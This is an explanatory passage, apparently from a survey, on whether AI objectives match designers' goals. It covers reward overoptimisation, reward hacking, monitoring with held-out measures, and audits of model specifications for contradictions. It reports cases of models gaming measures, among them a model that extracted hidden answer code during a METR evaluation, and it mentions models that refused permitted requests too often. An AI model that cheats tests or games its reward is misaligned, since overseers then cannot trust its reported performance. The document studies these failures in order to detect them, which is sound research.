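Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, start from the reward that the designer wrote, but treat it as evidence about the goal instead of a complete statement of it. Designers choose a reward that works in the situations they have in mind. It therefore says a lot about what they want in those situations and much less about what they want elsewhere. In terms of Bayes' rule:

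P(goal | reward, situations) ∝ P(reward | goal, situations) × P(goal)

Suppose the help-desk company wrote "one point per closed ticket" after trying the assistant only on customers who always replied. With those customers, a company that wanted problems solved would be just as likely to write this reward as one that wanted an empty queue. An auditor who thought the two goals equally likely before reading the reward should therefore still think so afterwards.

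Now a customer stops replying. Closing the ticket is worth 1 if the company wants an empty queue and −2 if it wants solved problems, while passing the ticket to a member of staff is worth 0.5 either way. If the two goals are equally likely, closing is worth −0.5 on average, so the assistant should pass the ticket on. If the company had instead tested the assistant on many silent customers and still written the same reward, the reward would be better evidence that it wanted an empty queue. If the probability of that goal were 90%, closing would be worth 0.7 on average and would be the better choice, although a system designed to avoid risk might still pass the ticket on.

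The study by Booth and colleagues supports the assumption behind this method, since many participants' rewards worked only in the easy layouts. But the method can only compare goals that someone has listed as possible, and it needs a record of the situations the designer considered. If too many goals remain plausible, the system may also be too cautious to be useful.

Developers can search for situations in which a reward would cause bad behaviour and show them to the designer. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) tested this with simulated driving and found that it produced better rewards than choosing situations at random or picking those that looked hardest. In one of the most useful situations, the car crashed on a road with only two other vehicles. The designer in these experiments was simulated and always worked from the correct reward. A human designer might not see which part of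 the reward had caused the crash.

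## Does the objective stay valid when a system is trained to maximise it?

Most checks compare an objective with the goal using behaviour that people have already seen, but training then changes that behaviour. At the help desk, the number of closed tickets may be a fair guide to solved problems while nobody is trying to raise it, but an assistant trained to raise it may close tickets in ways that no earlier assistant did.

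The economist Charles Goodhart described this difficulty in 1975 while writing about monetary policy. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) quotes his warning that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something. Goodhart described only a tendency, which fits the experiments better than the popular version of his law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Taken literally, the popular version would rule out every target.

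### How maximising a measure weakens it

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) discusses four mechanisms from a classification that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant published in 2018.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from selecting for luck. Suppose the company tests many versions of its assistant and keeps the one with the highest score. Each score *m* is the version's true quality *x* plus independent noise, so the winner is probably both good and lucky. If quality and noise are normally distributed with an average of zero, then

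E[*x* | *m*] = *m* × Var(*x*) / (Var(*x*) + Var(noise))

If the noise has a quarter of the variance of true quality, a version that scores 10 points above average has a true quality about 8 points above average. Under these assumptions, a higher score still means higher expected quality, so the company gains less than it hoped but is not worse off.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when training pushes behaviour outside the range in which people measured the relation between the objective and the real goal. For example, a reward model may learn from examples in which longer answers are better. Training against that model then produces answers longer than any of those examples, and at some length the extra words stop helping.

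In *causal* Goodhart, the system raises the measure without affecting the thing that normally raises it. Customers whose problems are solved often say thank you, so thanks are a good sign that a problem was solved. But an assistant that ends every message by asking for a thank-you will collect more thanks without solving more problems.

In *adversarial* Goodhart, a system deliberately manipulates the measure, as when an assistant edits the closure log. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that their results might not hold for models that could.

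### Objectives that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies objectives that include only some of the things people care about. In its example, the designers of a content feed care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the total value is the sum of the four. To represent limited attention and screen space, the example requires that the squares of the four numbers add up to no more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely difficult to measure. The designers reward only revenue and engagement quality.

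Suppose the feed starts with high diversity and well-being, neither of which can fall below zero, and the system shifts resources evenly towards the two rewarded qualities.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Specified objective | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

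The objective rises throughout, but the total value rises and then falls below its starting point. At first the system improves revenue and engagement, which had been neglected. After the midpoint, each further gain in the objective loses more value in diversity and well-being than it adds.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that such a loss is certain under four assumptions. The first is that people always prefer more of each quality. The second is that resources are limited, so more of one quality eventually means less of another. The third is that the system raises the objective as far as possible. The fourth is that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Under these assumptions, however low a level of value we pick, the system will end below it if at least one omitted quality can fall far enough.

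The theorem doesn't establish how soon the loss begins, and its assumptions can fail. For example, a help desk with idle capacity can close more tickets while treating customers better. If an omitted quality can't fall far, the loss may be small. But including every quality isn't enough to make an objective safe. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the model and finds conditions under which such an objective can still lead to a catastrophe, although this doesn't mean that most do.

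Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The first is for the system to hold the omitted qualities constant, which is difficult when nobody has listed them. The second is for people to keep revising the objective to cover whatever matters most at the time, provided the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for them to respond. In the table, people would add diversity and well-being to the objective around the midpoint.

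### The rise and fall of the true score

Gao and colleagues measured this effect in language models. Asking people to judge answers at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and used most of the labels to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against the smaller reward models and tracked how both the small models and the large one scored its answers. The small models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. Researchers call this *overoptimisation*.

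One method of optimising was *best-of-n*, in which the reward model selects the top-scoring of *n* answers, as in Malik and colleagues' test with 16. To measure the amount of optimisation, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original, in units called nats. For best-of-n it is about

KL = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

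If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in the true score follows the formula

*R*(*d*) = *d*(*a* − *bd*)

Here *a* is the initial rate of improvement, and *b* determines how quickly further optimisation undoes the improvement. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.1, the gain is 1.6 at *d* = 2 and peaks at 2.5 when *d* = 5. It falls back to 1.6 at *d* = 8 and to zero at *d* = 10, after which the answers are worse than the original ones. In general, the gain peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*) and reaches zero at twice that distance.

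These values of *a* and *b* only illustrate the shape. To reach *d* = 5 by best-of-n, the model would have to write about 200 billion answers to each prompt. Gao and colleagues went up to *n* = 60,000, where *d* is about 3.2. They chose the formula using results up to *n* = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for larger *n*.

Reinforcement learning moved the model much further from its starting point for the same improvement, and a different formula fitted it better:

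*R*(*d*) = *d*(*a* − *b* ln *d*)

More data and larger reward models improved the results. A larger language model started from a higher true score, but its score peaked at almost the same distance from the original model. A penalty for moving away from the original model worked much like stopping training early.

In this experiment the large reward model is right by definition, so the results don't measure the gap between the answers people prefer and what they really want. In practice, that gap would add to the problem.

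### What later studies add

The pattern also appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, which train a language model directly on preferences.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the standard and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain was roughly proportional to

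√min(ln *M*, *K*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the permitted KL divergence. It follows that the useful amount of optimisation grows only with the logarithm of the data. If each comparison is relevant to every prompt, going from 1,000 comparisons to 1,000,000 doubles the useful KL divergence, from about 7 nats to 14, and raises the gain by about 40%. The theory treats the quality of each answer as independent of every other answer, which is unrealistic, but the formula fitted the experiments closely.

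Other recent work uses rubrics, lists of criteria that another language model, the judge, checks in each answer. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the model on a separate set of medical questions, and both GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, marked the answers. Both judges' scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 then declined, while GPT-4o mini's climbed to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by 21.5 points from its peak.

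Yang and colleagues then left out a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no single trick would always earn a reward. With about half the criteria left out, the stronger judge's average score on the science questions late in training was 57.4%, compared with 50.4% without this change. The score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, so the change only reduced the problem.

The true score can fall early in training without rising first. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained to answer legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, its training reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. The KL divergence was still below 0.01 nats, so no fixed amount of KL divergence is safe for every reward. By the end of training, the model's answers were longer and had more citations and legal jargon, but its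 accuracy on a larger set of questions was 43 percentage points lower than before training.

Optimising an imperfect reward does not always make the answers worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward that is too high by the same amount for every answer. This reward still ranks the answers correctly, so best-of-n still picks the best one. The damage depends on whether the errors favour the answers that optimisation selects.

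### Why a low average error is not enough

Developers usually measure a reward model's average error on answers from before training. Suppose one in 10,000 of the help-desk assistant's answers falsely tells the customer that a refund is on its way. The reward model scores these answers 10 points too high and every other answer correctly, so its average error is 0.001 points. If training teaches the assistant to make this false promise every time, the average error becomes 10 points.

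According to a formula in OpenAI's explanation of Goodhart's law, restricting a model to a kind of answer that it originally gave with probability *p* takes enough optimisation to produce a KL divergence of −ln *p* from the original model, or about 9.2 nats for one in 10,000. If one answer in 10,000 contains a false promise, best-of-4 sampling would include such an answer among the candidates for about one prompt in 2,500. Best-of-10,000 would include one for 63% of prompts, and the reward model would pick it. Shang and colleagues observed that an error on an answer the model almost never writes does little harm, but this holds only while that answer stays rare.

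Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define *reward hacking* in a way that captures this problem. They start from a *base policy*, a way of behaving that people already know, such as ordinary human driving. A reward is a proxy if it correlates with the true reward across the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a system optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

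The definition allows a proxy to be very wrong in situations the base policy rarely reaches. It excludes rewards that nobody would have considered reasonable, such as the opposite of the goal. Under this definition, a mediocre system that still does better than the base policy isn't hacking its reward.

In one traffic example, the goal is to shorten everyone's journey and the proxy is average speed. When people drive normally, a higher average speed means shorter journeys. But self-driving cars trained to raise average speed learned to block the slip roads, so motorway traffic moved freely while the cars behind them on the slip roads waited indefinitely.

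If *r* is the correlation under the base policy, Laidlaw and colleagues proved that

true gain ≥ (1/*r*) × [proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²) × *χ*²)]

Both gains are in standard deviations under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence, *χ*², measures how far behaviour has moved from that policy, and it increases sharply when a system often does things that used to be rare. Suppose *r* is 0.8. A proxy gain of 1 with a *χ*² of 1 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5. If further training doubles the proxy gain to 2 but raises *χ*² to 16, the guaranteed minimum falls to −0.5. The system may still have improved, but the correlation no longer guarantees it.

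The formula suggests subtracting from the reward a penalty that grows with *χ*². The researchers tested this in five settings. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, and higher is better.

| Setting | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy with *χ*² penalty | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
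| Insulin doses (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Not tested |
| Watering tomatoes in a small grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Training on the proxy produced a policy that was worse than the base policy in every setting without a penalty and better in every setting with one, though only slightly better for the pandemic and the language model. The results with a penalty use whichever penalty strength gave the highest true reward. A developer who can't observe the true reward would need a reference measure to find that strength.

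### Auditing the highest scores

Errors in the highest scores do the most damage, so an auditor can look for them there. Kong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting Imagined Futures*, did this for robots that learn by imitating examples. One AI model generated a video predicting the result of a proposed series of movements, and a reward model scored the video. Some videos showed a firm grasp where the real attempt would have slipped.

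The researchers collected 32,000 pairs, each consisting of an imagined video and an actual attempt in a simulator. They trained a second model, the auditor, to detect overestimated movements, defined as those with a predicted score of at least 0.58, an actual score of at most 0.42, and a gap of at least 0.20 between the two. A new movement replaced an existing training example only if its predicted score was clearly better and the auditor estimated a low risk of overestimation.

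Robots trained on the selected examples succeeded in 76.25% of attempts, compared with 73.25% for robots trained on the existing examples. The auditor accounted for 1.47 points of this 3-point improvement, and the rest came from choosing movements by their predicted score. In recordings of three real-robot tasks, the method raised the share of selected attempts that were completed cleanly from 58% to 70%, a difference of only 7 attempts out of 60.

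The researchers also defined the auditor's actual score, combining progress, correctness, handling, stability and safety using weights they chose. The auditor could learn where the imagined videos were too optimistic, but it couldn't check whether those weights were right.

### When a system cheats on the test

Models have since become capable of the manipulation that Gao and colleagues left out. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits faults in the test environment or uses methods the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

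| How METR treats the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest of the three estimates is more than 20 times the lowest, although all three come from the same attempts. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success treats finding the answer as equivalent to doing the work. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

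METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It instead used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals in software and research abilities. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often models cheat, so the figures can't show how much of the problem comes from training.

### How to find the stopping point

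An auditor can watch for overoptimisation by tracking a reference measure that the training doesn't use. The procedure below adapts the one Yang and colleagues used with their two judges.

1. Choose a reference measure and a set of test cases, and keep both out of training.
2. Decide how often to check, how many cases to use and how large a fall will stop the training.
3. Record the objective and the reference before training begins.
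4. Repeat both measurements as optimisation increases, either at regular training steps or at rising values of *n*.
5. Stop when the reference falls by more than its margin of error, and go back to the best earlier version.
6. Measure that version again on new cases, and read the answers that score highest on the objective.

Suppose the help-desk company trains its assistant to close tickets and telephones 400 new customers at each check.

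| Training step | Tickets closed | Problems solved, according to customers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 60% |
| 100 | 78% | 67% |
| 200 | 84% | 71% |
| 300 | 90% | 69% |
| 400 | 95% | 60% |

The 2-point fall at step 300 could easily be chance. The 11-point fall from the peak by step 400 is well outside the margin of error of about 6.5 points, so the company should return to the version from step 200. That version's true rate is probably a little below 71%, because the company picked it for having the highest result. This is another example of regressional Goodhart and the reason to measure the version on new cases.

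The direction of the two curves is more informative than the distance between them. A judge that is always 20 points too strict creates a constant gap, but it can't make the reference fall while the objective rises. Errors that change with the answers could do that, so Yang and colleagues also examined which criteria the training judge was wrongly marking as met.

The company should act when the reference measure falls, even if the objective hasn't risen. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose reward stayed at 0.50 while the share of its answers that were exactly right fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

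*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that retraining the reward model on new human judgements slows overoptimisation, but that each round helps less than the one before.

### Is there a limit in principle?

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that developers of general-purpose AI need a fixed limit on optimisation. Developers can't express everything they want in a formal objective, and training never satisfies even the stated objective perfectly, because models, data and computing power are finite. Without a mathematical description of the resulting gap between what developers want and what the system does, nobody can tell whether that gap is harmless or would lead to disaster under strong optimisation. Because nobody can know in advance how much optimisation is too much, they conclude that continued optimisation is likely to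 end in irreversible loss of control.

Earlier theory gives some support to the first part of this argument. Laidlaw and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Joar Skalse and others that a proxy is guaranteed safe from hacking only if it is equivalent to the true reward up to scaling. But a proxy without this guarantee may still be useful if it is optimised less. OpenAI found that people preferred its question-answering model significantly more often when it chose the best of just four answers. In tasks such as summarisation, OpenAI could typically reach about 10 nats with reinforcement learning before the true objective began to fall.

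Even strong optimisation often does no harm in simple settings. Karwowski and colleagues ran 30,400 experiments in small simulated worlds with randomly chosen rewards, and the true reward fell after an initial rise in only 19.3% of them. In their geometric explanation, the possible behaviours form a many-sided solid, and training moves through it in the direction that raises the proxy reward fastest. When training reaches a face of the solid, it has to change direction, and the new direction may lower the true reward. This is less likely when the two rewards are close together. The 19.3% figure depends on how the researchers generated their worlds, so it isn't an estimate for real AI systems.

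They also derived a stopping rule that provably avoids the fall. Any such guarantee depends on how far the true reward can be from the proxy, and developers of general-purpose systems seldom know that. Maier and colleagues are therefore right that developers can't tell from the objective alone when it will stop being valid. But the same uncertainty makes their limit hard to set, because nobody could be sure that a particular limit was low enough.

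For a help desk, it makes more sense to find the limit by measurement. If the company trains too far, some customers get poor service for a month and it restores an earlier version. This works only if the damage is reversible and the reference measure stays accurate. A system that could do serious harm between two checks, or could manipulate the reference measure as well as the objective, needs a cautious limit before training starts, even though nobody can calculate that limit exactly.

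## How can a written specification be checked for faults?

Developers of language models also write objectives in ordinary prose, in documents called *model specifications*. They use the same document to train a model and to judge the result, so a model can learn the wrong behaviour from a fault in the text and still pass the test.

OpenAI published its first Model Spec in 2024. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI writes it mainly for people, so that staff, users, developers and policymakers can understand and debate how the models should behave. It describes the behavior OpenAI is aiming for, usually up to three months ahead of what the models do. Each rule has one of five levels of authority, which from highest to lowest are root, system, developer, user and guideline. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with more authority. For example,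 a user can override the default rule against abuse by asking for a joking insult, but can't override the safety rules to get help making a bomb.

Anthropic calls its equivalent document a constitution, and wrote it mainly for Claude itself. Mor, Abend and colleagues, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, describe it as an 84-page document, published in January 2026, that sets out Anthropic's values and the reasons for them. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, call it a detailed description of what Anthropic intends for Claude's values and behaviour. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that Anthropic uses it to create training examples and rank the model's answers. It absolutely prohibits some actions, such as helping to make biological weapons, but relies more on principles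 than on fixed rules. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models need to understand the reasons for their instructions to use good judgement in new situations.

An auditor can check whether a model follows a specification, or whether the specification itself is sound. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested whether six OpenAI models follow the Model Spec. They wrote 596 prompts covering 225 clauses, and another model graded each answer using the Spec and a short note on what the clause required in that case. Compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. This test measures only compliance, so a model could score 100% even if some of the clauses were foolish.

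In theory, the Spec alone should be enough to mark an answer, but Guo and Wolfe found that the marking notes made marking more accurate. They say the notes can also help them check where models already interpret the Spec as intended. If the marking model gives a different verdict without the note, the clause may be unclear.

Suppose the help-desk company instructs its assistant to close every ticket after three days of silence, and never to close a ticket while the fault remains. These instructions *contradict* each other when a customer with a broken printer stops replying. An instruction to pass urgent problems to staff is *ambiguous*, because people will disagree about whether a broken printer is urgent the day before a deadline. If no instruction covers a customer who writes in on someone else's behalf, the text has an *omission*.

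### Looking for places where models disagree

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for faults in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec by giving models difficult choices. The team included researchers from Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. Their procedure had five steps.

1. Take random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. For each pair, have a language model write a user's request that forces a choice between the two values. Then have it write two more versions, each from a user who already leans towards one of the values. This produced over 300,000 distinct scenarios.
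2. Collect answers from twelve models, five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI and one each from Google and xAI.
3. For each value, have Claude 4 Opus describe seven ways of answering, from strongly opposing the value (0) to strongly favouring it (6), and match each model's answer to one of them.
4. Calculate the standard deviation of the models' scores for each of the two values, and keep the larger one as the measure of disagreement.
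5. Give the Spec and the OpenAI models' answers to three AI judges (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), and go by the majority verdict.

One request was for a paragraph promising a company's board that moving to the cloud would definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. Suppose five models score 5, 5, 4, 1 and 1 for doing the task as asked, and 3, 3, 3, 4 and 3 for serving the business well. The standard deviations are about 1.8 and 0.4, and the disagreement is the larger of the two, 1.8. Zhang and colleagues counted 1.5 or more as high, which means at least two models' scores on the same measure differed by three or more points.

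They then checked the answers to 1,000 scenarios of each kind against the Spec. An answer failed if most judges found it non-compliant or couldn't tell.

| Result for the five OpenAI models | Random scenarios | Strong disagreement among all twelve models | Strong disagreement among OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pass | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| At least one fails | 23.9% | 60.7% | 82.1% |
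| All fail | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

Zhang and colleagues treat it as a sign that something is wrong with the specification when every model they test fails. If five models answer in very different ways and all of them fail, there may be no acceptable answer. An acceptable answer does exist if even one model passes, and a model that failed is then probably at fault itself.

The rise from 1.1% to 5.1% is weaker evidence than it looks, because every kind of failure was more common when the models disagreed. Among scenarios with at least one failure, all five models failed in 4.6% of the random ones (1.1 / 23.9) and in 6.2% of those where OpenAI's models disagreed strongly (5.1 / 82.1). Choosing scenarios with strong disagreement helps an auditor find joint failures faster, but much of the increase may be because those requests were harder.

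The researchers also read individual cases and found several kinds of fault. Some requests were for information that could be dangerous but also had legitimate research uses. Helping would break the safety rules, and refusing would break the rule to assume that users have good intentions. The rules contradict each other in these cases unless the text establishes which one takes priority.

Another user asked about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions. One answer emphasised fairness and another emphasised the market, and both failed the requirement to take an objective point of view. The Spec did not make clear what an objective view of such a question would be.

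A third case concerned missing detail. All five models refused to explain how to build a firearm from household items for self-defence. Only some also suggested safer ways for the user to protect themselves, but all the answers passed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the Spec lacked the detail to separate good answers from poor ones. Its writers might reply that they meant to set a minimum and leave the rest to the model.

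### What disagreement between the judges shows

The three judges often disagreed about whether an answer complied. Averaged over the three possible pairs, two judges gave the same verdict about 72% of the time. They passed about 60% of answers and flagged 40%, so they would have agreed 52% of the time by chance (0.6² + 0.4²). *Fleiss' kappa* measures agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement:

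*κ* = (0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.42

Some of the disagreements between judges point to unclear wording in the Spec. A parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model wrote one. The judge o3 passed the answer because it contained nothing false, but Claude 4 Sonnet failed it because leaving out established science made it less accurate. The judges applied different ideas of what it means to be factual, and the Spec's writers could settle this with an example.

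The judges' disagreements also make the failure rates less certain. In the scenarios that divided OpenAI's models most, all five models failed 9.7% of the time by majority verdict, but 49.4% of the time when one judge's objection was enough to fail an answer. An auditor should therefore treat joint failures as a list of cases for people to read, not a count of faults in the specification.

### Reading the text for contradictions

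*Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) applies a method called VeriSpec directly to the text of the Model Spec of 18 August 2026.

1. Replace the names of the company and its models, because language models often refuse to analyse the document with the real names in it.
2. Divide the text into rules. For each one, record its level of authority, when it applies and what it requires, along with any examples or exceptions that affect its meaning. The Spec contained 405 rules.
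3. Group rules that concern related behaviour and have the same authority. This produced 32 groups of 5 to 26 rules, which avoided comparing more than 80,000 pairs.
4. Have a language model, Claude Opus 5, search each group for contradictions five times. For each one it reports, it must describe a specific situation, explain why no response would satisfy both rules, and show that nothing in the surrounding text resolves the conflict.
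5. Have two people review each report independently, then discuss any case on which they disagree.

Let *A* be a rule's authority, *P* the condition under which it applies and *Q* what it then requires. Rules *i* and *j* are inconsistent if *Aᵢ* = *Aⱼ* and there is some possible situation *s* in which

*Pᵢ*(*s*) and *Pⱼ*(*s*) are both true, but no response satisfies both *Qᵢ*(*s*) and *Qⱼ*(*s*)

The two rules must have equal authority because the Spec already resolves conflicts between levels.

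VeriSpec produced 13 candidate inconsistencies after the researchers merged duplicates, and the reviewers confirmed five. It cost about $56 to run. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 5 the whole document and asked for inconsistencies, it reported 16, and the reviewers rejected them all. It often overlooked a nearby exception that resolved the conflict. When given the same 32 groups but not required to justify each report, the model reported 221 inconsistencies, and the reviewers confirmed three. Searching one section at a time found only one, because the conflicting rules were usually in different sections.

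### The missing bracket

One confirmed contradiction concerns requests to edit code. Suppose a user pastes in a program that won't run because a bracket is missing, and asks the assistant to add explanatory comments and return only the code. Under one rule, an assistant transforming a text should change only what the user asked it to change, but under another, code that someone intends to run should typically contain no syntax errors. Both rules have user-level authority.

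If the assistant adds only the comments, the code still won't run because of the missing bracket. If it also adds the bracket, it makes a change the user didn't ask for. It can't mention the problem outside the code, because the user wants only the code.

A defender of the Spec could argue that the word "typically" allows an exception here. The assistant could also mark the missing bracket with a comment in the code, which would at least warn the user. But the Spec doesn't require this solution, and a different model could just as reasonably repair the code. OpenAI could remove the conflict with one sentence about what to do when a user asks for comments on broken code.

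The other four confirmed cases are as follows.

| Authority | Conflicting rules | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| System | Obey local law; tell users about anything left out for legal reasons | A law requires an omission and also forbids mentioning it |
| User | State clearly that human rights violations are wrong; don't impose an objective view on creative work | A user wants a fictional speech in favour of slavery |
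| User | Transform text without comment if software will read the result; point out false premises | A developer wants a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" |
| User | The assistant may be polite to avoid worsening concerns about self-image; don't flatter users | A mother who put her child at risk asks to hear that she isn't a bad mother |

The last case is the weakest. The politeness rule permits reassurance but doesn't require it, so an assistant that answers honestly without flattering the mother breaks neither rule. This isn't an inconsistency by the researchers' definition, although the text could be clearer about what the assistant should do. The legal case is much stronger, because both rules impose a duty and the assistant can't fulfil both.

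### What each method can miss

When two models behave differently, the cause may be a fault in how one of them was trained rather than a fault in the specification. OpenAI acknowledges that training can lag behind changes to the Spec, can accidentally teach the wrong behaviour and can't cover every situation. Xie and colleagues add that nobody outside the company knows which version of the Spec it used to train a given model.

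Shared training can also make all the models fail in the same way. All five of OpenAI's models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, and the judges ruled that this broke the Spec. Zhang and colleagues saw a conflict between the rules on accuracy and those on presenting a range of views. But in one of the Spec's examples, the model should help with a business plan for a tobacco company without raising moral objections. So the text may have been clear enough, and the models may have learned to refuse too often.

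A contradiction can also go unnoticed if all the models resolve it in the same way. If every model leaves the bracket out, the scenario produces no disagreement, and the judges may not notice that the models broke a rule. VeriSpec can find this contradiction because it doesn't depend on what the models do.

However, VeriSpec compares only rules that are already in the text, so it can't find missing rules. It would not reveal that the help-desk company's instructions fail to cover customers who write in on behalf of others. Its definition of a conflict also covers only pairs of rules. Suppose the company tells its assistant to use no more than two sentences, to begin with a one-sentence apology, and to give the solution and a safety warning in separate sentences. Any two of these instructions are compatible, but the assistant can't follow all three because the apology, solution and warning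 would take at least three sentences.

Nobody knows how many contradictions VeriSpec missed. An auditor could estimate this by planting some in a copy of the text and counting how many the method finds.

The two studies also differ on the highest level of authority. Zhang and colleagues described frequent conflicts there between assuming good intentions and preventing harm, while the reviewers in the VeriSpec study confirmed no contradictions. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list four revisions between the versions the two teams examined, including one in September 2025 that changed the levels themselves. OpenAI may have fixed the conflicts, or the VeriSpec reviewers may have applied a stricter standard.

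Neither team audited Claude's constitution. Xie and colleagues say their method would also work on it, but the constitution relies on principles and judgement, so it has fewer rules with a clear condition and a clear requirement. An auditor would probably learn more by checking whether different readers reach the same conclusion about the same case.

OpenAI sets a similar standard for its own rules. When one reader answers a realistic request, another should be able to tell clearly whether the answer follows the rules. To test a specification against this standard and also find omissions, an auditor can give several people the text and a sample of real requests, then ask each person to decide what the model should do and mark the passage that settles it. If they mark different passages that lead to different answers, the text may contain a contradiction. If they mark the same passage but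 interpret it differently, it is ambiguous. If nobody can find a relevant passage, there is an omission. The sample should include unusual requests, because the writers have probably already thought about the common ones.

### Revising the text

Xie and colleagues say the Model Spec's developers responded positively to the five reports and began internal discussions. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, had earlier listed conflicts between rules of equal authority among his longer-term concerns about the document.

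A clarified rule can still conflict with other rules. The August 2026 revision clarified how assistants should handle false premises, but the reviewers found a conflict in that version between pointing out false premises and transforming text without comment.

OpenAI published another revision on 29 October 2026. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the company reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI says its models don't yet fully reflect the new text. It is unclear from the coverage whether the company has removed the five contradictions.

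The new emphasis on intent could help with some of these faults. A model that takes account of what the user wants might point out the missing bracket in a broken program. But relying on intent also leaves more to the model's judgement, so an explicit contradiction could become an ambiguity that is harder to find. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thezvi observes that the five values often conflict and that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what to do in difficult cases. An auditor can test whether an example adds much by giving readers the rule with and without it and comparing their decisions about hard cases.

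A revision can also create new conflicts by changing a rule's authority. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI made it a user-level principle for a model to control and disclose the side effects of its actions. This was previously a root-level rule, according to thezvi, so it would have prevailed over any conflicting user-level rule. Now its rank no longer settles such conflicts, so an auditor should compare it with the other user-level rules again.

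A text can require the wrong behaviour even if both methods find no fault in it, as the three-day rule would if it were the help desk's only instruction. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people and compared their views with its Model Spec.

People can also disagree about a rule that everyone understands. Suppose a user tells the model not to let them order sweets on impulse, and later asks for a lava cake. Under the October revision, the model should check before ordering, but place the order if the user says they still want the cake. thezvi accepts this rule as reasonable, but thinks people should be able to make their earlier instructions harder to override.

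## What can be checked when the goal itself is in dispute?

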